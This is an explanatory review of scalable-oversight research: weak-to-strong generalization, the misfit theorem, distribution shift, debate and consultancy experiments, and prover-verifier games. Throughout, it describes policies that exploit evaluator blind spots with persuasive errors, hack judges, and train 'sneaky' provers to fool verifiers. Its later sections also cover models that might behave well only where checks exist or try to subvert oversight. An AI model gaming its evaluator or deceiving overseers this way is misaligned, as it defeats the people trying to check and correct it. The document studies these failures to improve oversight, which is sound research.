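The method reinforces the answers the student already favors, so it helps only if those answers are usually right. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for small students. It also made no improvement, or made results worse, on some datasets where the gap was small or where larger models did worse even with correct labels. And since it requires knowing roughly how many examples should be labeled yes, it is hard to apply beyond classification to tasks such as writing an essay or a program.

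### What students did with their supervisors' errors

A student model trained on faulty labels can fail by learning to predict its supervisor's labels, including the errors. Burns and colleagues connect this to the human simulator in the ELK report, which gives the answer a person would give, even when that answer is wrong. They looked for this failure in three ways.

First, they followed the student's accuracy during training. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the student had been through the training data once. The student was learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorizing individual labels, since it hadn't seen any example twice. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have given a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end, but finding that moment, again, requires the correct labels.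 The confidence loss greatly reduced this problem.

Second, they measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. After plain fine-tuning, this rate was consistently high and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and its student agrees with it on 80%. They can share a right answer on at most 70% of questions, so the student has copied a wrong answer on at least 10%, which is at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

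Third, they compared students of different sizes and were surprised to find that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller ones, even though training pushed all of them to imitate and the larger ones had more capacity to do it. The trend held for language tasks, chess and reward modelling. If it also held for human supervisors, more capable models would be less prone to the human simulator failure, the opposite of the concern raised in the ELK report.

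Burns and colleagues used artificial labels to show that how much a student model improves on its supervisor depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. They built one set of supervisors from a subset of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce their judgements exactly. Students trained by these supervisors barely improved on them. For comparison, Burns and colleagues took correct labels and flipped some at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels themselves, because random flips have no pattern to learn and cancel out over many examples.

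In a more extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's verdict into every prompt so that the student could easily copy it. With plain fine-tuning, average PGR fell from about 20% on the unmodified tasks to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to about 5%, although a few tasks still showed real improvement. So the headline figures apply to errors that small language models make and large ones find hard to copy. People's errors may be easier to copy, because models train on text that is full of them.

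Another experiment suggests that the copying may be partly superficial. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to pick out the correct answers. The probe averaged 72% accuracy on the original models. It reached 78% when they first fine-tuned a model on the supervisor's faulty labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Fine-tuning on the faulty labels had made the correct answers easier to find in the model's activations than its own answers would suggest. A developer without correct labels would need another way to train the probe.

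### Why the student can improve on its labels

Random errors cancel out, but real supervisors make errors with patterns. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out conditions under which a student improves on such a supervisor anyway. Their result concerns tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. It uses one more quantity, the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the trained student and the supervisor it was trained to match:

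student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

So the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to imitate it.

The proof represents the supervisor's predictions, the student's predictions and the true answers as points w, s and g. The squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their values. The student can only produce predictions in some set V. The theorem assumes that V contains g and is convex, which means that if the student could learn either of two functions, it could also learn any weighted average of them. V is convex, for instance, when training changes only the last linear layer of a network.

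Training on the supervisor's labels, with unlimited data, picks the point of V closest to w. That point is s, the projection of w onto V. Now split the difference between supervisor and truth into two steps, w − g = (w − s) + (s − g), square it and average:

distance(w, g) = distance(w, s) + distance(s, g) + 2 × average of (w − s)(s − g)

The inequality follows if the last term isn't negative. To see that it isn't, move a small fraction t of the way from s towards g. Because V is convex and contains both points, the new point is also in V, so it can't be closer to w than s is. Its squared distance from w works out as:

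distance(w, s) + 2t × average of (w − s)(s − g) + t² × distance(s, g)

Since this is at least distance(w, s), the last two terms together can't be negative. If we divide them by t and let t shrink to zero, the term with distance(s, g) vanishes and twice the average of (w − s)(s − g) remains, so that average can't be negative either. The angle at s between the supervisor and the truth is therefore at least a right angle, which makes the side from supervisor to truth the longest in the triangle.

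An invented example shows which errors disappear. Two questions differ only in wording, and the true answer to both is 10. The supervisor, misled by the wording, answers 13 and 9. The student represents the two questions identically, so it must give both the same answer, and the answer that best fits the supervisor's labels is 11. The supervisor's average squared error is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5. The misfit between the student's answers and the labels is (4 + 4) / 2 = 4. The student's own error is 1, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

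The student has lost the part of the supervisor's error that depended on wording, because it could not represent that part, but it still answers too high by 1 on average. If the supervisor had answered 13 both times, the student would have matched it with a misfit of zero and would not have improved on it. A blind spot that the student can represent, such as a tendency to overrate confident answers, therefore remains in full after training. This fits the artificial-label experiments, in which students gained almost nothing from supervisors they could reproduce exactly.

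The theorem fits less obviously with the finding that larger students copy fewer errors, since a larger model can generally express more functions and so should match errors more easily. Charikar and colleagues attribute the difference between strong and weak models to the quality of their internal representations. A model with better representations may need only a simple function to express the truth but a complicated one to express a small model's errors. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes good representations and doesn't explain where they come from.

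In the paper's experiments, on synthetic data and on predicting properties of molecules, the gain matched the misfit closely but not exactly. On one set of molecules, the best of eight supervisors had an error minus misfit of 0.90, while the student's true error was 1.07, higher than the simple inequality allows. A second theorem covers such cases by adding error terms for students that can only approximate the truth and for limited training data.

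A student's disagreement with its supervisor isn't by itself evidence of improvement. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model with poor representations learned from the one with good ones, the amount of disagreement measured how much accuracy the student had lost. When pretraining data was scarce, the larger model had the worse representations, and its disagreements were again mistakes. A developer therefore has to know that a student is more reliable than the human labels before counting its departures from them as corrections.

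The original theorem covers numerical prediction, but most of the experiments by Burns and colleagues involve classification. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to a wider family of error measures that includes cross-entropy, the usual one for classifiers. It also relaxes the convexity assumption, which real networks generally don't satisfy when training adjusts all their layers. This version uses blends of several strong models and has an additional error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models in the blend grows.

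### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the experiments described so far, the supervisor labelled the same kind of example that it had learned from. People supervising a very capable model might not have that advantage. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) compare these people to a radiologist who knows the images from one type of scanner but has to read scans from another. The researchers trained supervisor models on one distribution of examples and had them label examples from a different one.

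In their first test, the supervisor learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled photographs with 19 types of artificial corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor, so PGR was negative. They then used three image collections with natural shifts: wildlife photographs from new camera locations, medical images from new hospitals, and satellite images from a different period. The supervisor was AlexNet and the student a strong vision model, much as in the worked example above.

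| Images | Shift | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | None | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| Wildlife | New camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Medical | New hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite | Different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The student recovered about 60% of the gap without a shift, but an average of 1.8% with one. The ceilings show that the student could learn these tasks well. Its ceiling on the wildlife photographs was almost 95% accuracy, but it identified less than half of them after training on the supervisor's labels.

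Students did better on text. In sentiment analysis of product reviews from unfamiliar reviewers, PGR ranged from 11% to 50% depending on the models, and on medical exam questions from another country it was about 18%. Jeon and colleagues also tested preference training, with supervisors that had learned to judge helpfulness and then had to judge harmlessness. The student recovered 22% of the gap, about the same as without the shift. But the shifted test used three times as many training examples, so the comparison probably understates how much the shift hurt performance.

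Burns and colleagues had found a related problem in chess. They fine-tuned models only on easy puzzles, all correctly labeled, to simulate a supervisor who is reliable on easy cases but can't label hard ones. The models improved on the test puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

The shifts in the image experiments came from differences in cameras, hospitals and dates, and were unrelated to the supervisor's weaknesses. In RLHF, policy optimization shifts outputs towards whatever the evaluator approves, which could plausibly do more harm than an accidental shift of the same size.

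Jeon and colleagues propose a partial remedy called RAVEN, which uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student. The student trains first on examples where all the supervisors agree. Training then alternates between adjusting the student to fit the weighted labels and adjusting the weights to fit the student's predictions. In most cases the largest weight went to the most accurate supervisor, although the method uses no correct labels. With three supervisors, average PGR on the shifted images rose from 1.8% to 16%, so most of the gap remained.

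The method works because the supervisors make different mistakes, and their accuracy varied far more than usual under distribution shift. When they all make the same mistake on an example, every weighting of their labels gives the same wrong label. The method also counts that example as easy because the supervisors agree, so the student trains on the wrong label in the first phase.

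## From 2023: what the small-model experiments leave out, and the replies

In all of these experiments, the student learns from labels on examples that the researchers chose. It may copy the supervisor's errors, but it isn't rewarded for producing answers that the supervisor would approve. In RLHF, by contrast, the policy writes the answers that the evaluator judges, and training moves it towards whatever the evaluator approves. Good results from a student trained on faulty labels therefore don't show that it is safe to train a model against a faulty evaluator.

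How much this objection matters depends on what the experiments are for. *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* suggests treating the experiments as a model of the oversight problem that helps researchers develop methods, although people usually discuss weak-to-strong generalization as a method itself. A method can work even if a small language model is a poor stand-in for a person, but a forecast about human oversight needs a stand-in that resembles people in the relevant ways. Burns and colleagues said their design removed one of the main differences between earlier experiments and the real problem, but they named others that remained and didn't claim to have such a stand-in.

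### Copying errors and seeking them

A student that copies its supervisor perfectly is as accurate as the supervisor, and it makes each kind of error only as often as the dataset contains examples that trigger it. In the worked example near the start, blind-spot errors made up 2% of the starting policy's outputs, so a student tested on those outputs could lose at most 2 percentage points of accuracy by copying the blind spot. After the policy had trained hard on the evaluator's approval, blind-spot errors made up 83% of its outputs.

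Chess was the only task in which the student models of Burns and colleagues had to produce an answer instead of judging one. Even there, training rewarded a student for matching the supervisor's move, and the supervisor never assessed the student's proposed moves. A bad move that looked brilliant would therefore have been rewarded only if the supervisor would have played it too.

The misfit inequality of Charikar and colleagues doesn't cover error-seeking either. According to the inequality, a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to imitate the supervisor, but every quantity involved is an average over one fixed distribution of examples. An invented example shows what happens when a policy changes that distribution.

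A supervisor rates answers out of 10. Plain and ornate versions of ordinary answers each make up 49% of outputs. Both deserve a 6, but the supervisor gives the plain version a 5 and the ornate one a 9. The remaining 2% are persuasive errors that deserve a 2 but get a 9. The student can't distinguish the two ordinary versions, but it can recognize the persuasive errors, so training on the supervisor's ratings teaches it to give ordinary answers a 7, the average of 5 and 9, and persuasive errors a 9.

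| Answers being rated | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error | Misfit | Student's average rating | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 5.88 | 1.96 | 3.92 | 7.04 | 5.92 |
| Persuasive errors only | 49 | 49 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Plain answers only | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 |

On the original mix, the student's error is a third of the supervisor's, exactly as the inequality predicts. But a policy that maximizes the student's rating will produce only persuasive errors. The student's error then equals the supervisor's, and true quality falls by two-thirds while the rating rises. The inequality still holds, but it guarantees no improvement because the misfit is zero.

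The inequality fails on plain answers alone, since it would require the student's error to be no more than 1 − 4 = −3, and an error can't be negative. The proof relies on the student's ratings being the best fit to the supervisor's on the same distribution the inequality is applied to, and a 7 was the best fit only when half the ordinary answers were ornate. Retraining the student on the new answers would restore the inequality, but the supervisor would still give persuasive errors a 9.

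### Can a policy train against such a reward model?

Burns and colleagues left this question open. They listed as future work whether developers could use reinforcement learning to optimize a policy against a reward model that had learned well from weak labels. Their wider plan for aligning superhuman models assumes either that a small amount of optimization will be enough or that researchers can make what the student has learned robust to more optimization. They said the plan's assumptions weren't necessarily valid by default.

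They also described a more cautious use, in which people question the trained model by hand instead of using it as a reward model. A person asking a few hundred questions searches for the model's mistakes much less thoroughly than training on millions of samples does. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, written soon after the paper he co-authored, Jan Leike listed several ways to use such reward models in training and said the team hadn't yet studied how robust they were to optimization.

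Even when no policy is trained against them, these reward models can lose their advantage over their supervisors on new data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter students on labels from supervisors with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Each pair learned from one dataset of human preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness. The researchers then tested the models on other datasets about the same quality, with different prompts, answer styles and annotation rules. After plain training on one harmlessness dataset, a student was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor on matching test data, but only 0.52 points more accurate on one of the other datasets.

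Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels shifts the student's internal representations towards features specific to one dataset. Their method penalizes the student for moving those representations far from where they started, and it did best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. One student trained this way beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on matching data and by 4.69 points on a second dataset, but fell 2.61 points behind on a third. These differences are small and go in both directions, so they don't amount to a collapse, but they do mean that a developer can't predict a student's advantage on new data from its advantage on old data. As in the earlier image experiments, nobody chose the new data to expose the students' weaknesses.

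Later studies tested optimization directly, using ordinary language models as judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that judges accepted more answers after training, but accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training models to debate each other reduced exploitation of a weaker judge.

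### Whose errors are easier to learn?

Burns and colleagues named two main differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models. They called the first imitation saliency. Language models learn from human writing, which describes at length what people believe and how they go wrong, so a future model will probably be good at predicting a human rater's mistakes. GPT-4 had no comparable preparation for predicting the mistakes of a GPT-2-level model. It may therefore have avoided copying its supervisor's mistakes more easily than future models will avoid copying people's, and the researchers warned that this could inflate their results.

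To see how much the kind of error matters, they made several sets of labels that were as accurate as a small model's but wrong in different places. In one set, the errors were random. In others, the errors fell on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the examples where a strong model trained on correct labels was least sure, or those where it was most confidently right. The students' results varied widely across these equally accurate sets.

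Students also picked up errors on the longest prompts much faster than they did a small model's own errors. When the errors were random, they often kept improving throughout training. Burns and colleagues cautioned that it is trivial to choose errors that give good results, and that what matters is the structure of human errors, which they hadn't tested.

In another experiment, they started with a supervisor whose judgements the student could reproduce exactly, then flipped some of its labels at random. The student learned the supervisor's original pattern of judgements despite the flips, and recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before them. Human ratings presumably contain both random errors, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, and consistent biases, such as most raters favouring a confident tone. A strong student should be able to correct for the random errors,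 but it may keep the preference for confidence.

A 2025 blog post with the same title as the OpenAI paper, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, argues that the improvement must disappear once the student can model its teacher's errors. It compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't learn the typos and so ignores them. But if the reader could also work out the typist's habits and had enough pages to learn from, predicting the typos would fit the text better than ignoring them.

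EleutherAI, a research group that reproduced the effect with open models on 21 language datasets, explains it in similar terms. On its account, the labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, but the student starts with a strong leaning towards the truth. A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the labels could overcome that leaning. Suppose a supervisor follows a rule that gives the wrong label on 20% of examples. The student has two hypotheses, that the labels are the truth with 20% random errors or that they follow the rule, which predicts every label. Each label multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by about 1.65 on average. Even if the truth started out a million times more likely in the student's estimate, the rule would typically overtake it after about 28 labels.

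The OpenAI students trained on far more labels than that and still disagreed with their supervisors. Training a neural network isn't exact Bayesian updating, but the most likely explanation is that these students couldn't represent their supervisor's rule or couldn't easily find it. The 2025 post compares this to emulating an old games console, which takes a much more powerful computer to do faithfully. A student may need to be far more capable than its supervisor to imitate it. If so, the trend of larger students copying fewer errors could reverse at a wider capability gap than OpenAI tested, and the reversal could come sooner with human supervisors.

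The post adds that copying gets easier if the student's pretraining data contains a lot of the supervisor's output. Pretraining data from today's web presumably includes plenty of text by other models, so newer small-model experiments may be somewhat closer to the case of human supervisors than the original ones.

A policy that has learned a lot about people's errors could also find their blind spots more easily. If it has learned what people find convincing, it will probably produce a larger share of persuasive errors from the start, and in the worked example that starting share accounted for most of the difference between the two policies. Small-model experiments can miss this effect because they don't optimize for approval and because their strong models have learned little about their evaluators.

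### Knowledge that the student has already seen

The second difference is pretraining leakage. GPT-4 had probably read material similar to many of the test questions, such as simple science questions with human answers. Weak labels then only have to draw out an ability the model has seen people demonstrate. Human writing can't demonstrate superhuman ability, so a model that has it must have acquired it some other way, and it may be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues thought leakage, too, could make their results overly optimistic. They conjectured that it helps prompted models more than fine-tuned ones.

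One of their experiments avoided the problem by having AlexNet label images for stronger vision models. Those students had previously learned only from unlabelled images, and they still recovered about half of the gap. This suggests that weak supervision can draw out knowledge that the student didn't learn from labelled answers. But the images belonged to everyday categories that people can check, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same would hold for knowledge that people lack.

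Leakage mainly affects whether the student knows the right answer and will give it. It doesn't directly make blind spots easier to find, but it could indirectly affect how often training exploits them. Optimization can raise approval by making correct answers more common if the model readily produces them, but if they are rare among its samples, there may be only persuasive errors to reinforce. Researchers who test on familiar material could therefore underestimate how often training reinforces persuasive errors.

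### Even and uneven gaps in ability

A GPT-2-level model is worse than GPT-4 at nearly everything, but people are better than AI at some tasks and worse at others. Leike observed at the time that GPT-4 would beat anyone at a trivia quiz and lose to most educated people at arithmetic. Those examples are dated, but people and models still have different strengths. Burns and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in chess, where puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models and vice versa. When they had GPT-4 rank questions by difficulty, it tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context in some of them may have made them easier for small models.

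An evaluator who is less capable than a model overall may still be stronger in some areas, which can help them catch its errors. Someone who knows a company's finances may catch an absurd figure in an otherwise expert report, even if they couldn't have written any of it. A small supervisor model has few such strengths, which is one reason to think that experiments that use one understate how well people can evaluate stronger models.

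But optimization responds to the evaluator's weakest points more than to its average accuracy. Suppose that wrong answers come in five equally common kinds, and that two evaluators each approve 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The first approves 20% of the wrong answers of each kind. The second approves all wrong answers of one kind and none of the other four. A policy trained on the first evaluator's approval does best by answering correctly, while one trained on the second's does best by giving the kind of wrong answer that is always approved. A test of overall accuracy wouldn't distinguish these evaluators.

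A small model can be worse than GPT-4 across the board and still have a few errors that it almost always approves. Late in training, the judges in Wang's experiments approved between 47% and 99% of wrong answers, depending on the pairing. The fact that people and small models are good at different things therefore doesn't settle whether people have more blind spots. It does mean that their blind spots will differ, so finding or fixing a small model's is little help in locating a person's.

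Leike also concluded that a model that outperforms human researchers at every relevant task will be far ahead of them at many of those tasks, because it will catch up with them last at its weakest skill. By the time a model leads people in every skill by a gap like the one in the experiments, its lead in some skills may be much wider, and people would have little hope of spotting errors there unaided.

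### What human evaluators can do

The supervisor in a weak-to-strong experiment labels each example once, without looking anything up, revising a label or getting the student's reasons for disagreeing. Human evaluators can do all of this, and they can also think for longer, run the code and call in a specialist. If they discover that a policy has fooled them, they can change the task, as OpenAI's researchers did when they drew white lines in the robot hand's scene. An experiment without these options could easily make oversight look less reliable than it is.

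Developers also don't have to ask for judgements that nobody can make. If raters know they are guessing between two plans they can't understand, a sensible developer will stop collecting their ratings and find another way to judge the plans. Blind spots are more dangerous than this kind of ignorance because raters feel sure of their mistaken judgements.

Evaluating work is also often easier than producing it. Leike says that in the InstructGPT work, the contractors' ability to evaluate answers corresponded to 100 to 1,000 times more pretraining computation than their ability to write them. If that holds more widely, a model could become better than people at producing work well before it outgrows their ability to assess it. He used this gap in an estimate for models up to 10,000 times beyond human level in effective pretraining computation. Easier evaluation might cover a factor of 10 to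 100 and plain weak-to-strong training another factor of 10, leaving the rest to better oversight. He called the overall figure a rough educated guess with sizeable error bars. The InstructGPT comparison covers ordinary requests, so it provides little evidence about tasks where a policy has learned to make errors look right.

Perhaps the best reply to the objection about error-seeking is that developers usually have some access to the truth. A policy that exploits a blind spot makes a rare error common, and anyone with a reliable check can easily find common errors. In the worked example, 5% of outputs were blind-spot errors after light optimization, so experts who carefully checked 60 random outputs would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. After heavy optimization, checking three random outputs would find one more than 99% of the time. A developer with only a few dozen expert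 reviews would still learn that the approval figures were misleading.

This works only if the experts can recognize the error. When nobody can, a larger sample doesn't help. Random checks may also miss a policy that errs only in rare situations, which might be the important ones. Finding the problem doesn't fix it either, since the developer still needs a better evaluator for the next round of training. Such checks are scarce for superhuman models. This is why EleutherAI concluded that weak-to-strong generalization isn't a complete solution: even if a model generalizes as hoped, someone has to verify that it did, using a signal more reliable than unaided human judgement.

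Leike suggested comparing a model's answers with each other when there is no direct way to check them. Developers can ask the same question in different ways, compare the solution to a whole problem with solutions to its parts, or have another copy of the model criticize the work. A model that gives false answers would have to keep them consistent across all these checks, and each added check makes that harder. The argument is persuasive as long as the checks aren't used in training. If developers reward the model for passing them, training can favour errors that are consistent as well as convincing.

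Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors in the language tasks and in reward modelling. This also counts in favour of the analogue, though the supervisors were all small models. The argument from imitation saliency is plausible, but it remains a prediction. Burns and colleagues suggested checking it by having children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest current models and seeing whether the results resemble those with small models. The errors would then be real human errors, and researchers would still have the correct answers. The study would still measure copying, unless it also trained a model to win the children's approval.

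### Combining better supervision with better generalization

In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a post written with help from three colleagues, Ansh Radhakrishnan argues that researchers should stop treating the two approaches in the title as competitors. Scalable oversight tries to make the evaluator stronger, often by having AI systems criticize each other's work. Weak-to-strong methods accept a weak evaluator and try to make the model being trained generalize well from the evaluator's labels. Both aim to train a model on tasks where its supervisors can't reliably judge the answers, so researchers should compare them on the same tasks and combine them where that helps.

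In one proposed combination, a person compares two answers, asks the model to criticize both, and records how confident they are in their choice. Developers then train a reward model on only the confident choices, or on all of them with the confidence loss. In another, a person splits a task into parts and gives them to copies of a weaker model. A stronger model learns to imitate this whole arrangement from labels with some added noise, which is meant to discourage it from merely simulating its supervisors.

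Preliminary experiments by Burns and colleagues give limited support to two of these ingredients. Keeping only the labels that a small supervisor was most confident about helped when its labels were around 60% accurate, but not once they reached 70 to 80%. Adding noise made students worse at simulating their supervisors, as intended, but didn't improve their accuracy. Results with people might differ, particularly if criticism from the model makes raters' confidence more meaningful. But selecting confident labels can't remove a blind spot unless the criticism first exposes the errors, because raters otherwise reliably approve them and may well do so with confidence.

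Radhakrishnan explains why few researchers had combined the two approaches. Oversight methods need an evaluator that can at least follow instructions, and a GPT-2-level supervisor can't. In 2023, the models that could follow instructions were too close in ability to the best models to leave a wide gap. The early weak-to-strong results are also limited as evidence about assisted human oversight, because their supervisors were too weak for any assistance to help.

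The post also proposes getting correct answers from subjects that may be as hard as the ones where people can't judge AI systems' work, but easier to check because people have studied them for longer. Radhakrishnan tentatively suggests the design of secure cryptographic protocols as a counterpart to AI safety research. Developers could train models with strong supervision on such subjects and hope that good behaviour carries over to others of similar difficulty, which may happen more easily than from easy problems to hard ones. They could also run sandwiching tests on these subjects with the models they plan to deploy, so they wouldn't have to extrapolate from small models.

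Radhakrishnan acknowledges that a model could probably tell the checkable subjects from the others, so a deliberately deceptive model might behave well only where people could check. Ordinary training could produce similar behavior without deliberate deception if evaluators approve correct work in cryptography and convincing work elsewhere.

Radhakrishnan would compare methods under two assumptions. If models aren't trying to subvert oversight, researchers can withhold the correct answers and see which method gets the best work out of the model, as in sandwiching. If models might be trying to subvert it, one team should train copies of the model to undermine the method, and another should show that the method still works. Radhakrishnan was unsure how this second test could give much confidence in weak-to-strong methods. A commenter on the post expected those methods to fail the test and some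 oversight methods to pass it.

A policy trained on human approval fits neither assumption well. It may not intend to defeat its evaluator, but training still selects outputs that get past the evaluator. The sandwiching test would cover this case only if the researchers trained a policy on the evaluator's approval before grading the policy's work.

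## 2023 to 2026: experiments that train a stronger model to convince a weaker judge

Some experiments reward a stronger model for convincing a weaker judge, while the researchers withhold the correct answers. In the first experiments, a model argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it. Later ones used reinforcement learning and tracked the model's accuracy as the judges' approval of its answers rose. The judges ranged from small language models to contractors who had a minute or less per answer.

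### One adviser or two debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) took reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, the short-story benchmark that Bowman and colleagues had used. Only the stronger model could read the story. The judge read the model's arguments and then picked one of two answers.

In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question the adviser. The adviser defends the wrong answer in half the cases, and the judge doesn't know which half. In debate, two copies of the model argue for opposite answers over three rounds. In both, a program marks the quotations that match the story word for word, which makes it harder to pass off invented evidence.

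Khan and colleagues optimized the arguments by selection, without training. In the strongest setting, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy that hadn't read the story picked the one it rated most persuasive. This is best-of-N sampling with predicted approval as the reward. The table shows how often judges then chose the right answer.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
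|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

As harder selection made the models more persuasive, the model judge's accuracy fell with single advisers but rose with debaters.

With a single adviser, the judge's accuracy is the average of two rates: how often it accepts a right answer and how often it rejects a wrong one. As an invented example, suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so its accuracy is 70%. Selection then raises its acceptance rates to 84% for right answers and 60% for wrong ones. Average approval rises from 60% to 72%, but accuracy falls to 62% because wrong answers gained more. In the experiment, approval also rose while accuracy fell, for the same reason. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, which left them more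 room to improve at defending wrong ones.

In debate, both sides get better at persuading, but the facts of the story favour the side arguing for the right answer. That side's advantage grew as the debaters improved.

Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies, which have a single adviser, and 12% of debates. In about three-quarters of the wrong consultancies, the judge failed to draw out evidence that the adviser had omitted. The judge went along with the adviser without any plausible evidence in only 14% of them. So most of the misleading advisers quoted real passages selectively, and a judge who can't read the story has no way to know what is missing.

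When GPT-4-Turbo judged each debate three times and the researchers took the majority verdict, it made 19% fewer mistakes. In consultancies, where the judge hears from a single adviser, extra votes slightly reduced accuracy. More capable model judges also did much better than weaker ones in debates but hardly any better in consultancies. Both results fit the earlier point that more ratings remove only random mistakes.

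There is less evidence on persuasiveness for human judges than for model judges. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates that used arguments from Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, which were both less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo. People judged these debates less accurately than GPT-4-Turbo's, which matches the trend for model judges. But people were about equally accurate with the two weaker models, although model judges had rated one far more persuasive than the other.

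The judge in this experiment was handicapped only because it couldn't read the story. With access to the story, GPT-4-Turbo got 92.5% of the questions right. A judge like that can follow any argument once it sees the relevant passage, but a person checking a superhuman model may not be able to.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a gap in ability by using judge models weaker than the debaters. They also extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions that involve images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned a side, so debate's advantage doesn't depend on hiding a story from the judge.

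Assigning the adviser a random side is a severe test, though, because the adviser then has to defend a wrong answer half the time, far more often than a good model would choose one. The test shows how much damage a persuasive advocate can do, but it doesn't account for the fact that RLHF can also make right answers more common.

Anthropic had already trained debaters in 2023. That autumn, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported in a progress update on single-turn debates about the same kind of story. According to the summary in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), training made the debaters more convincing and the judges more accurate. Because the judges were trained too, the improvement doesn't show how accurate a fixed judge would have been.

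### Training against a much smaller verifier

In their own experiment, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning and two models with a wide gap in ability. A large model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, wrote step-by-step solutions to school maths problems. A smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be right. In the main experiments, pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth of the computation used to pretrain the prover. Every problem had a known answer, so a program could check the result.

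The researchers wanted solutions that people could check. When they rewarded the prover only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but it began to work through each one in several ways and later wrote largely unintelligible text. Contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging its work. So training can produce work that people struggle to evaluate even when it rewards only correct answers.

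Their alternative is a game with two conditions for success. Completeness requires a helpful prover to give correct solutions that the verifier accepts. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution that a hostile prover of the same kind could write.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to a way of scoring and the provers then respond as well as they can, this game has a stable outcome exactly when both conditions hold. If the verifier accepted some wrong solution, a hostile prover would switch to it, and if the helpful prover gave a wrong answer, it could get a higher reward by switching to a right one. The proof assumes that a prover can produce any solution, and it doesn't show that a small verifier can meet the conditions.

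In practice, the researchers repeated three steps:

1. They trained the verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning. For each problem, a prompt gave it one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for convincing solutions that were right, and in the "sneaky" role for convincing solutions that were wrong.
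3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, then restarted both models from their original state.

Each solution's reward depended on how its verifier score compared with the average for that problem and role. A solution that scored below average earned −1. One that scored above average earned the difference if its correctness matched the role, and lost the difference if it didn't. For example, a sneaky solution that scored 0.8 above average would earn 0.8 if it was wrong and lose 0.8 if it was right.

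In the early rounds, the sneaky prover learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier scored as highly as the helpful prover's right ones. In later rounds, it needed more and more training steps to do this. The helpful prover solved more problems from round to round, but fewer than the prover trained only on correctness.

The results depended on the details of the reward. The researchers also tried a reward that gave a fixed penalty to any solution whose correctness didn't match its role, however convincing it was. Solutions from the two roles then developed visibly different styles, and the verifier didn't steadily become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues think it learned to recognize the styles instead of the errors. An evaluator that does this can score well on its training data without getting better at spotting mistakes.

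### What happened when approval was the whole reward

Ordinary RLHF has no sneaky prover, because nobody rewards a model for being wrong. But Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version without roles that rewarded the prover with the verifier's score. They call it iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

They ran each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions to its training problems were correct, with a limit of 8,000 steps in their test of robustness. Because the 20% is a stopping rule, it doesn't show where accuracy would have settled. But a prover that could solve most of these problems ended up giving wrong answers at least four times out of five, even though it wasn't rewarded for errors as such.

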